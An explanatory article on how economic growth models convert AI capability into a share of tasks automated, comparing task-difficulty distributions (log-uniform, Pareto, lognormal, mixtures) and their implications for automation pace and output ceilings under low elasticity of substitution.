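# How growth models turn AI capability into a share of tasks automated

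## Why do growth models need a distribution of task difficulty?

An economic growth model is a set of equations that links an economy's inputs, such as labour, machines and ideas, to its output over time. US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that artificial intelligence (AI) will raise that rate, though perhaps slowly. To quantify this effect, an economist needs a rule that converts progress in AI into an amount of work that machines can do. Most modellers base the rule on a difficulty distribution, which is an assumption about how many of the economy's tasks are easy for machines, how many are hard, and how much harder the hardest are than the rest.

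### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In these models, a task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, and a job is a bundle of tasks. For example, O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists teaching as one of an economist's main tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide teaching into much smaller, unchanging "atomistic" tasks, such as recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and reading students' faces to judge how they are doing. (They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task a person can.) A machine that grades problem sets automates one of these tasks without replacing the economist.

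Measuring automation by task gives a very different result from measuring it by job. According to Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), AI could do all the work in only about 1 percent of US jobs without significant human oversight. It could do between 90 and 99 percent of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment, but a count of fully automated jobs would include almost none of that work.

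The task view goes back to Zeira (1998) and to Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), and Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Many later modellers hold the list of tasks fixed, even though the economy keeps inventing occupations. Korinek and Suh argue that a new occupation recombines old tasks. A "prompt engineer", for example, defines a goal, writes, reads, evaluates and decides whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat novelty as a new procedure for an old task, as when farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and now a GPS-steered tractor.

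### Which tasks fall, and when

A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine does it more cheaply. In Jones and Tonetti's notation, a unit of capital costs r and produces ψₖ units of the task, while a unit of labour costs w and produces ψₗ. The firm automates when

ψₖ / r ≥ ψₗ / w,

that is, when a dollar spent on the machine buys at least as much of the task as a dollar spent on a worker. Machines improve faster than people do, so one task after another crosses the line.

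The order and spacing of those crossings matter a great deal. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and AI climbs one step a year on a scale of difficulty. If one task sits on each step, machines take over a tenth of the work every year for ten years. If eight tasks sit on the second step, one on the ninth and one on the tenth, then with AI improving at the same speed, machines take over nothing in the first year, 80 percent of the work in the second, and nothing more for the next six years.

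One way around the problem is to assume a path for automation directly. Aghion and colleagues did this, supposing for instance that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and acknowledged that economists did not know enough to derive the path from anything more fundamental. But if the path is fixed in advance, the automated share stays the same whether developers double their spending on chips or progress stalls. Modellers who want the share to depend on the technology have to represent AI's capability separately from the difficulty of tasks.

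### Three parts and one identity

Models of this kind therefore have three parts. The *capability frontier*, I(t), is the greatest task difficulty that machines can handle at date t. The *difficulty distribution*, Φ, gives for any level of difficulty the share of tasks at or below it, so it starts at zero and climbs towards one. The *production function* turns the automated share, together with the available machines and workers, into output. A single identity joins the first two parts:

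f(t) = Φ(I(t))

The automated share f at time t is the share of tasks whose difficulty is at or below the frontier at that time. In the lopsided economy above, the frontier is 2 in the second year and Φ(2) is 0.8, so f is 0.8. As the frontier rises, f grows quickly where many tasks have about the same difficulty as the frontier and slowly where few do.

The identity relies on the strong assumption that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, and that an AI can do every task up to some level and none above it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Real AI systems can fail at some tasks while succeeding at harder ones, so a single scale can only approximate their abilities.

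Difficulty also has no natural unit. Stretching the scale would move the tasks and the frontier together and leave f unchanged. Φ therefore has empirical content only once a modeller chooses a measurable quantity to represent difficulty. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses the computing power needed to train an AI that can do the task. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI investment and growth, follows Davidson's approach. Korinek and Suh use the computing power a machine needs to execute the task, although one of the trends they cite for the frontier's growth is in training compute, a different quantity. Tadepalli, who studies the automation of AI research, uses the time a human expert needs to do the task.

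| Model | Difficulty of a task | Capability frontier | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Compute to execute it | An index that grows at a constant rate | Atomistic tasks |
| Davidson | Effective compute to train an AI that can do it | Largest training run | Cognitive tasks, by economic value in 2020 |
| *GATE* | Effective compute to train an AI that can do it | Largest training run, extended by extra computing at the time of use | Labour tasks, all equal |
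| Tadepalli | Hours a human expert needs | Longest task AI can do | Hours of AI research work |

### Effective compute

Compute is short for computing power, and modellers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a chip performs. Raw FLOP leave out better algorithms, which let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute puts them back in. Davidson defines it as physical compute multiplied by the quality of software, so that one FLOP spent with the algorithms of 2025 might be worth ten spent with those of 2020. For the largest training run, the one that produces the most capable system, this gives

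effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips cost half as much and budgets triple, effective compute rises twelvefold, a little over one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

Modellers let this number stand in for capability partly because of empirical evidence. Researchers have found "scaling laws", simple formulas that predict an AI system's performance from the resources used to train it, and *GATE* relies on them heavily. It also cites estimates that the raw compute needed for a given benchmark accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months, which modellers can use to set a rate for the software term. The number is also convenient. Compute has a price, so a modeller can trace a loop from income to investment, to a bigger training run, to a larger automated share, and back to income.

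Capability also depends on inference, the computing a system uses while it works. In *GATE*, one or two orders of magnitude of extra inference make up for about one order of magnitude of training, up to a limit. At the less favourable rate, a system trained with 10³⁰ FLOP can match one trained with 10³¹ if it uses a hundred times the usual inference on a hard problem. Past the limit, only a larger training run can increase capability.

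Computing power is an imperfect proxy for task difficulty. The Davidson and Epoch AI models both leave out the supply of training data and represent all algorithmic progress with a single multiplier. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines instead become more productive at a task as data accumulate, so automation is slower for tasks with little data. A task that needs only modest computing power could still go unautomated for years because nobody has recorded people doing it.

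### From the automated share to output

Once f is known, output depends on how well the plentiful tasks can make up for the scarce ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. If σ is below one, the tasks are complements, and relative quantity rises by a smaller percentage than relative price falls, so the cheaper task ends up with a smaller share of spending.

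In Jones's example, computers invert matrices at enormous speed, and people decide which matrix to invert. Suppose the two tasks have equal weight and output is 1 when each runs at level 1. If σ is 0.5, ten times as much matrix inversion raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. More inversion alone can't raise output to 2, because the amount of choosing hasn't changed. If σ were 2, the tasks would be substitutes, and the same hundredfold increase would raise output to about 30.

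Most of these modellers set σ below one. Epoch AI rules out higher values in *GATE*, Korinek and Suh generally assume σ is below one, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The history of computing fits this assumption. Jones and Tonetti point out that a chip holds some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. Yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

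With a whole continuum of tasks the arithmetic works in the same way. Korinek and Suh spread the capital stock K evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/f, and the workforce L over the others, so each gets L/(1 − f). Workers whose tasks go to machines move to the tasks that remain. When σ is 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / [ f²/K + (1 − f)²/L ].

In an economy with ten units of capital and one of labour, output is 1 when nothing is automated. It rises to 3.6 when machines do half the tasks, 9.6 when they do 80 percent, and a maximum of 11 when they do ten elevenths. Beyond that point, more automation adds nothing until someone builds more machines, because an automated task already gets no more input than a human one. People then do some of the tasks that machines could do.

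### Four meanings of "share automated"

That last case shows why "share of tasks automated" needs a careful definition even inside a model. Forecasters and journalists use the phrase for at least four quantities. Suppose an AI system can grade the economist's problem sets as well as a teaching assistant does. Grading is then *technically feasible* to automate. It is *profitable* to automate if running the system, checking its grading and reorganising the course around it together cost less than the assistant. It is *actually automated* once the department switches to the system. Grading also makes up some *share of today's wage bill*, which may be much smaller or larger than its share of the number of tasks.

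The gaps between these quantities are wide. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the feasible share at about 20 percent of US job tasks, based on a 2023 study of what AI might be able to do. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) started from estimates of this kind and added costs. According to MIT Sloan, it estimated that AI would profitably perform only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model, which measures exposure by wages, finds that 40 percent of current labour income is potentially exposed to generative AI, almost twice Acemoglu's figure for exposure. The fourfold drop from feasible to profitable is more useful than the 20 percent figure itself, which is a poor guide to what is feasible at the end of 2026 because the 2023 study predates today's AI agents.

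Actual use is also lower than feasible use. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has built a measure called observed exposure. It takes the tasks that language models could in theory speed up and tracks which ones show automated use at work. Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who developed the measure, found that adoption in most sectors is a fraction of what is feasible. They measured only the use of Claude, so they will have missed some adoption.

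In growth models, the wage-bill share is the measure most likely to mislead. It is a sensible weight for small changes, and Acemoglu estimates the gain in GDP from the fraction of tasks affected and the average cost saving on them. Over a long period of automation, the weights change, because complements make up a smaller share of spending as they become cheaper. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which the automated fraction of tasks climbs towards 100 percent while automated goods settle at about a third of GDP and labour keeps earning the other two thirds.

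Modellers combine the four meanings differently. In *GATE*, f is the feasible share, and a planner decides how much computing power to devote to each feasible task. Davidson counts tasks that AI could "readily" perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. AI could readily perform 20% of tasks by this measure while actually being used for a much smaller share.

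### An assumed curve

Nobody has observed Φ for the economy as a whole. A task's difficulty for machines becomes observable when a machine first does the task, so the evidence covers, at best, the part of the curve that the frontier has already passed. Even that part is poorly measured. Tadepalli notes that no comprehensive list of AI research tasks exists, let alone a record of which ones AI performs. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals.

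Ranking tasks by how hard they feel to people would put many of them in the wrong order for a machine. Korinek and Suh recall the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that seeing feels effortless to people although it occupies much of the brain. Arithmetic feels harder, but a sum that takes a computer one operation may take a brain the equivalent of billions.

So modellers choose a curve, though their equations would work with one of any other shape. Korinek and Suh use several, one for each scenario. In *GATE*, Epoch AI estimates the curve's starting point by matching current world spending on computing, and lets users set where the curve begins to climb and where it reaches 100 percent.

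## How does the shape of the distribution set the pace of automation?

Most modellers assume that AI capability grows exponentially, so the frontier moves at a roughly steady speed along a logarithmic scale of task difficulty. Each year, machines take over the tasks that the frontier passes. The pace of automation therefore depends on how densely tasks are packed along each part of the scale.

### The hazard rule

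Let u be the base-10 logarithm of the frontier and v its speed, in orders of magnitude a year. G(u) is the share of tasks whose log difficulty is at or below u, and g(u), the slope of G, is the density of tasks at that point. The automated share is f = G(u), and it rises at

df/dt = g(u) × v.

This gives percentage points a year. The automation rate x compares the same flow with the work people still do, so it divides by the remaining share:

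x = [g(u) / (1 − G(u))] × v.

Statisticians call the term in square brackets a hazard rate. Engineers use it for the chance that a machine still running at a given age breaks down just then. Here log difficulty corresponds to age, and automation to breakdown. The automation rate, x, is therefore the hazard rate of log difficulty at the frontier multiplied by the growth rate of log capability. Suppose 5 percent of the remaining tasks lie within the next tenth of an order of magnitude of difficulty. The hazard rate is then about 0.5 per order of magnitude. If the frontier moves half an order of magnitude a year, x is about 25 percent a year.

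x is an annual rate measured at one instant. If x stays at 12.5 percent for a year, AI automates 11.8 percent of the tasks that remained at the start, because the remainder shrinks during the year. Near the end of a fast transition, x can exceed 100 percent.

Like f, x doesn't depend on the unit of difficulty, provided the same unit applies to tasks and frontier.

### Four shapes

The simplest assumption is that difficulty is *uniform in logarithms*, with the same share of tasks in every order of magnitude. If a share f₀ is already automated and the rest spans D orders of magnitude, then

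f(t) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × vt/D,

until t reaches D/v and nothing is left. Machines take over a constant number of percentage points a year. Since the remainder keeps shrinking, x rises, and it always equals one divided by the years left: 12.5 percent with eight years to go, 50 percent with two, 100 percent with one. *GATE* uses this shape, as do Korinek and Suh in the scenarios where AI learns to do everything. Epoch AI follows Davidson in calling the distance D, measured in effective compute, the FLOP gap.

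Under a *Pareto* distribution, the share of tasks harder than I falls as a power of I, in proportion to I⁻ᵏ. Multiplying capability by ten always leaves the same fraction of the remaining tasks undone, however many tenfold gains came before. The hazard is constant, so x is constant too, at k times the growth rate of capability, and

f(t) = 1 − (1 − f₀) × e⁻ˣᵗ.

If task difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, automation never finishes. Korinek and Suh use this distribution for their business-as-usual scenario, and Tadepalli uses it for AI research, measuring difficulty in hours. At the central estimate of the shape parameter for AI research, k = 1.31, each doubling of the longest task AI can do automates about 60 percent of the remaining research work. That share is 30 percent at the low end of the estimated range (k = 0.52) and 73 percent at the high end (k = 1.87).

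If task difficulty follows a Pareto distribution and capability grows exponentially, the hazard per year is constant. The hazard per unit of difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, but the frontier's yearly advance grows in proportion to I, so the two effects cancel. Reliability textbooks list the Pareto among distributions with a falling hazard because they measure the hazard against the variable itself, which here is difficulty, rather than against time.

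A *lognormal* distribution is a bell curve on the log scale, with most tasks near a middle difficulty and few at either extreme. The automated share therefore follows an S-curve, rising slowly through the easy tasks, fastest when the frontier reaches the median task, and slowly again afterwards. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) illustrates the first half of this curve with a similar humped distribution, on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. As the frontier moves from 0.09 in 2025 to just over 0.30 in 2045, the automated share rises from 10 to 60 percent. Another advance of the same size would add only about 30 percentage points.

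For the lognormal, x keeps rising even as the S-curve flattens at the top. Past the peak, the number of tasks automated each year falls, but the number of tasks remaining falls faster. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) gives the proof. The hazard of a standard bell curve at z standard deviations above its middle, H(z), is always at least z. Its slope is H(z) × (H(z) − z), which therefore can't be negative.

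The last shape is a *mixture* of a mass of easy tasks and a long tail of hard ones. Suppose 80 percent of tasks are still to be automated, half of them at a rate of 20 percent a year and half at 5 percent. At first x is the average of the two rates, 12.5 percent. Because the easy tasks are automated sooner, hard ones make up a growing share of the remainder, and x falls to 7.7 percent after ten years and eventually to 5, even though neither group's rate has changed. The same effect occurs in hard drives. According to *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a fleet that pools several models, each with its own constant failure rate, appears to have a higher failure rate early on, even though no individual drive is more likely to fail when new.

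The easy mass doesn't have to have a constant rate of its own. One of Korinek and Suh's scenarios combines a log-uniform mass, which runs out on a fixed date, with a Pareto tail. In such a mixture, x can rise steeply until the easy mass runs out, then fall almost immediately to the tail's rate.

### When the rate rises and when it falls

A general test covers most single-peaked shapes. If the logarithm of the density of log difficulty plots as a straight line or bends downward everywhere, the density is called log-concave, and its hazard never falls. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (Zou, 2025) collects the relevant results. The bell curve and the flat, log-uniform density are both log-concave. The Pareto is the borderline case because its density on the log scale is an exponential, whose logarithm is a straight line, and its hazard is constant.

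If a log-concave density also has a maximum difficulty, the hazard rises strictly up to that maximum. *Multivariate Log-Concave Distributions as a Nearly Parametric Model* (2009) proves that it goes to infinity there. The last tasks on a finite list with a hardest member therefore tend to be automated in quick succession.

How soon the rush comes depends on the exponent β in Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution, which they set to 1, the log-uniform case. A higher β makes the hardest tasks rarer, and x equals β divided by the years left. An economy with an x of 12.5 percent today would finish automating in 8 years if β is 1, in 16 if β is 2 and in 24 if β is 3. With a large β, the bounded distribution is hard to tell from a Pareto for a long time, even though a Pareto has no end.

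The test doesn't cover mixtures, because adding two log-concave densities can produce one that isn't log-concave. A mixture's hazard can fall permanently, or fall and later rise again. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyses a mixture whose hazard always follows the second pattern. An economy could follow it too if its tasks formed two clumps, such as desk work followed by physical work, with little in between. Automation would stall after the first clump and pick up at the second. The stall would look just like the start of an endless tail.

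### One starting point, four futures

For a fair comparison, each shape starts with machines doing 20 percent of tasks and capability growing by half an order of magnitude a year. In the log-uniform case, the remaining 80 percent of tasks spans four orders of magnitude, so the automated share rises by 10 percentage points a year and x starts at 10/80, or 12.5 percent.

The other three shapes can match that pace. For the Pareto, x stays at 12.5 percent, which means each tenfold gain in capability automates 22 percent of what remains. The lognormal needs a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude. The mixture matches the pace with 40 points of the remaining work in an easy mass spread evenly over the next 2.5 orders of magnitude, and 40 points in a Pareto tail that shrinks by 5 percent a year.

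| Shape | Years to 50% automated | Years to 90% | Years to 99% | x at 50% | x at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 20% | 100% |
| Lognormal | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 28.5% | 63% |
| Pareto | 3.8 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Easy mass and long tail | 3.0 | 27.7 | 73.8 | 19% | 5% |

Automation reaches 50 percent of tasks within a year and a half of the same date under all four distributions, but takes anywhere from 8 to 74 years to reach 99 percent. Under the Pareto, going from 90 to 99 percent takes longer than reaching 90 percent, and requires capability to grow by another nine orders of magnitude. Under the lognormal, automation reaches 90 percent a year earlier than under the log-uniform, because more tasks are in the middle of the difficulty range, but reaches 99 percent a year later, because there is no upper limit on task difficulty.

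Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that the case for slow automation requires a "wide and/or fat-tailed" distribution of the resources that tasks demand. Widening the log-uniform distribution from four orders of magnitude to ten multiplies every date by 2.5 and cuts the pace from 10 points a year to 4, which anyone tracking automation would soon notice. A fat tail, by contrast, can delay the last tasks by decades while barely changing the first few years. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt the slow case partly because the largest plausible gap they know of between AI with noticeable economic effects and full automation is about ten orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, the frontier would cross that gap in 20 years. If they are right about the gap, the Pareto row is wrong, because it never reaches full automation.

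### When capability growth speeds up

Everything so far holds v fixed. By the hazard rule, x is proportional to v, so doubling the frontier's speed doubles x at every point and halves every date in the table.

Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Tadepalli cites January 2026 figures from the evaluator METR on the length of software and research tasks that AI completes half the time. That length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023, which is about 50 percent faster. With k at 1.31, the slower trend would remove about 82 percent of the remaining human work in AI research in a year, and the faster trend would remove about 92 percent. The estimate of k comes from only 96 test tasks, so the comparison between the trends is more reliable than either percentage.

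Continuous acceleration saves the most time when the distribution has a long tail. If capability initially grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and that growth rate itself rises by 10 percent a year, the log-uniform distribution reaches 99 percent automation after 5.8 years instead of 7.9. The Pareto distribution reaches it after 15.1 years instead of 35.1, because by then the frontier is moving more than four times as fast as at the start. Under the Pareto distribution, x also stops being constant and rises by 10 percent a year, along with the growth rate.

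In general, the percentage growth of x is the percentage growth of the hazard plus that of v. In the mixture of 20 percent and 5 percent tasks, the hazard initially falls by about 4.5 percent a year, so capability growth would have to speed up by that much annually to hold x steady. Data on x alone therefore can't identify the distribution. If automation speeds up, the frontier may have reached a dense stretch of tasks, or AI may be improving faster. Telling the two apart requires a separate measurement of capability.

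### What the early years reveal

Even with capability known exactly, the first few years of the worked example say little about the last tasks. These are the automated shares, to the nearest percent:

| Shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Easy mass and long tail | 30% | 40% | 50% | 69% |
| Pareto | 29% | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Lognormal | 31% | 45% | 59% | 83% |

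The shares of tasks automated under the log-uniform and the Pareto differ by 0.6 percentage points after one year and 2.3 after two. No existing measure of automation is that precise. Penn Wharton's estimate of the work exposed to AI, for example, is almost double Acemoglu's. The lognormal diverges sooner, so a few years of good data might show whether the distribution has a hump. The same data would not distinguish the log-uniform from the mixture, although one reaches 90 percent automation in year 7 and the other in year 28.

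Forecasters have met this problem when extrapolating S-curves for epidemics, oil production and the spread of technologies, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They construct curves that coincide up to the point of fastest growth and share the same ceiling, but approach it at very different speeds. Early data contain very little information about what will later slow growth, though plenty about what drives it. When the researchers repeatedly fitted a standard S-curve to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept falling close to the date of each forecast until the real turning point arrived.

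Choosing a simple curve with few parameters doesn't help, because its definite answer about the end comes from the choice of curve. Sandberg and colleagues call this result "spurious certainty". They point out that if late adopters of a technology behave differently from early ones, data on the early ones can't be used to predict when adoption will level off. Hard tasks may differ from easy ones in the same way.

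A natural check would be whether x is rising, since a pure Pareto tail keeps it flat. In the log-uniform case, x averages 13.4 percent in the first year, 15.4 in the second and 18.2 in the third. In the mixture, it averages 13.3, 15.2 and 17.7 over the same years, then climbs to about 31 percent before dropping to 5 percent in year five, when the easy tasks run out.

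## Why does a tail of hard tasks delay growth?

In the comparison above, the economy with a long tail at first automated as quickly as the log-uniform one, then took decades longer to finish. How much that delay reduces growth depends on how much the automated tasks can add to output while people still do the hard ones.

If tasks are complements, automating some of them may add little to output. A *weak link* is a task that limits total output because no amount of the others can replace it. Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993 and called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that went brittle in the cold and caused the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of a car in which some parts could probably handle 300 miles an hour, but the parts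 that couldn't limit its top speed. Jones and Tonetti describe the extreme case, in which there are infinite amounts of every task but one and output equals the amount of that one task.

### The ceiling

Suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of a share f of the economy's tasks, all equally important, and people do the rest. To find output, write p for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive whenever σ is below one. The production function is then

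Y⁻ᵖ = the average of y⁻ᵖ over all tasks,

where y is the amount of each task. The term y⁻ᵖ measures how much a task's scarcity holds output back. It equals 1 for a task that people do at the same level as before automation, and zero for a task that machines supply without limit. If the displaced workers do nothing else, the average falls from 1 to 1 − f, and output rises from 1 to

(1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

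If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour. Output goes up by that factor again, and the ceiling becomes

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, p is 1 and the arithmetic is the same as for average speed. If a journey has 100 equal stretches that each take an hour, a traveller who can cover 90 of them instantly finishes in 10 hours instead of 100. Only speeding up the other ten stretches can shorten the journey further.

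| Share automated | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The numbers are multiples of output before any automation. With σ at 0.3 and 90 percent of tasks automated, unlimited machines multiply output by only 2.7, and moving workers to the remaining tasks multiplies it by another ten. So the assumption about whether workers can move can matter more than any assumption about how good the machines are. *GATE* includes only the two extremes, no movement and free movement, and uses free movement by default.

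These are ceilings because they assume unlimited machines. In the earlier example with ten units of capital, one of labour and σ at 0.5, automating 80 percent of tasks raised output to 9.6, compared with a ceiling of 25.

### Most of the gain comes at the end

With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, automating 50 percent of tasks raises the ceiling from 1 to 4. Automating 90 percent raises it to 100, and automating 99 percent raises it to 10,000. About 99 percent of the total gain therefore comes from the last nine percentage points, or 91 percent if workers stay where they are.

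In the four futures of the previous section, going from 90 to 99 percent automation takes about a year if difficulty is log-uniform, but 46 years if a mass of easy tasks is followed by a long tail of hard ones. The ceiling on output rises a hundredfold in either case, so an economy with a long tail may look almost fully automated for a generation while most of the possible increase in output is still to come.

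Jones concludes that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, "which delays the large gains." For the amount of output, this follows directly from the table, but growth rates need more care because they are proportional. Each time the human share of tasks halves, whether from 100 percent to 50 or from 2 percent to 1, the ceiling on output rises by the same factor, which is 4 when σ is 0.5 and workers move. Percentage growth therefore depends on how quickly the human share halves, which can happen quickly at any stage.

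### From ceilings to growth rates

The automation rate x is the rate at which the human share, 1 − f, shrinks. With free movement the ceiling is that share raised to the power −1/(1 − σ), so it grows at

x / (1 − σ).

Part of this growth, equal to x, comes from the workforce concentrating on fewer tasks. The rest, xσ/(1 − σ), comes from the disappearance of weak links, and only this part remains if displaced workers stay idle.

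| Automation rate | σ | Maximum growth, workers move | Maximum growth, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.3 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 2% a year | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| 12.5% a year | 0.3 | 17.9% | 5.4% |
| 12.5% a year | 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% |

The rates in the table are for an economy where capital is already abundant, the workforce is constant and people get no better at their tasks. A growing or improving workforce would add to these rates. An economy that starts out short of machines could also grow faster for a while as it catches up with its ceiling.

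Jones and Tonetti estimate an automation rate of roughly 2 percent for US private business since 1950. The Pareto economy in the four futures has a constant rate of 12.5 percent. It never finishes automating, but its output can double every 2.8 years indefinitely if σ is 0.5.

An endless tail therefore means slow growth only if x is low. To keep growth at the historical 2 percent a year, x would have to be 1 percent with σ at 0.5, or 1.4 percent with σ at 0.3. Those rates are hard to reconcile with fast progress in AI unless the tail is extremely thick. If capability grows tenfold every two years, even an x of 2 percent means that each tenfold gain automates only 4 percent of the remaining tasks, compared with 22 percent in the Pareto economy.

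Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) blames Jones's forecasts of slow growth almost entirely on his low elasticity, not on his automation rate. With free movement, however, the growth limit suggests that the automation rate matters more. At an automation rate x of 2 percent, raising the elasticity σ from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts maximum growth from 2.5 to 4 percent. Leaving σ at 0.2 and raising x to 12.5 percent lifts it to 15.6 percent. Even if σ were zero, so that no task could make up for any other, output could still grow at x. Despite blaming the elasticity, Bayesian Investor treats the automation rate as the thing to forecast, which these figures support. The reason given is that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

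### How endless automation can produce steady growth

The growth limit comes from a result in work on AI by Aghion and colleagues, who wanted to know how an economy could automate for two centuries without growth speeding up or people running out of work. They assume a constant automation rate, as Korinek and Suh do in their business-as-usual scenario. A fixed number of workers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so labour per task grows exponentially, and in the long run output grows at a constant rate.

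Even when growth is steady, spending keeps shifting from automated industries to the work people still do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing part of the economy. Machines keep their overall share of income only because automation keeps spreading to more tasks. If automation stopped in this model, growth would eventually stop too.

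The result holds under fairly narrow conditions. Automation has to be the only form of technical progress. When Aghion and colleagues also let machines improve, as when a combine harvester replaces a tractor, growth is no longer steady in general. The fraction automated each year also can't be too large relative to investment, or the supply of machines falls behind. The growth rate becomes steady only as f approaches one, so the result may not describe a modern economy, where people still do a substantial share of tasks.

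Still, it explains how a century of computers, engines and electric power could coincide with growth of about 2 percent a year. Automating more tasks at the old rate sustains growth without speeding it up. AI can speed up growth through this channel only by raising x.

### Tasks that machines never do

A Pareto tail never runs out, but any given task in it eventually becomes automatable. Long-run growth is very different if some tasks never do. If 5 percent of tasks always need humans, Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite automation of the other 95 percent multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Their calculation holds labour on the last 5 percent of tasks fixed. If the economy started with no automation and the whole workforce moved to those tasks, the factor would be 72.

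Either way, the gain from automation is finite. Once every task that machines can do has been automated, growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, plus any growth in the workforce. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year.

That end could be a long way off, and growth could be very fast until then. If machines took over 12.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year until only 5 percent were left, the process would take 24 years, and output could grow at 17.9 percent a year throughout. At an automation rate of 2 percent, it would take 150 years. So a permanent remainder of unautomated tasks limits the total gain from automation, but doesn't by itself make growth slow in the coming decades.

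Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. Both are forecasts about the tail, and the ceiling formula can't determine which is right. Under that formula, the first forecast implies an upper limit of a factor of 72, while the second implies no upper limit.

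### How low does the elasticity have to be?

All of these ceilings require σ to be below one. As σ approaches one, the exponents σ/(1 − σ) and 1/(1 − σ) grow without limit. Jones and Tonetti note that when σ is exactly one, output becomes infinite if even a single task becomes infinitely productive. Above one, plentiful tasks can replace scarce ones, so a few tasks that only people can do barely limit output.

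When σ equals one, growth can explode long before automation is complete. Aghion and colleagues work through a case in which machines do half the tasks in production and half in research. If new ideas raise output strongly enough, income still becomes infinite in finite time. When σ is below one, automating the same share of tasks does not cause an explosion, because human labour becomes the scarce input and limits how much the other inputs can add to output.

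An elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) only slightly below one does little to limit growth. If machines automate 90 percent of tasks and workers can move freely to the rest, output can rise to at most 27 times its original level when σ is 0.3, 100 times when it is 0.5 and 10,000 times when it is 0.75. The hardest tenth of tasks can keep output near today's level only if σ is well below one.

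The evidence favours a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), though it is indirect. Economists have mostly measured how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that arrives at 0.3, and newer studies with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms also hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, which comes from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates, including some based on occupations, exceed one. Since the ceilings are so sensitive to σ, this disagreement leaves the size of any delay quite uncertain.

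### Measuring the gain by cost share

Nobody can count the economy's tasks, but statisticians do measure what people spend on them. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks accounts for the same share of spending as of the average in the production function above. Making the group unlimited removes that share. If s is its share of GDP and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

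This is the same formula as the ceiling for workers who stay put, with s in place of f. When s is small, the gain is about sσ/(1 − σ), which equals s when σ is 0.5.

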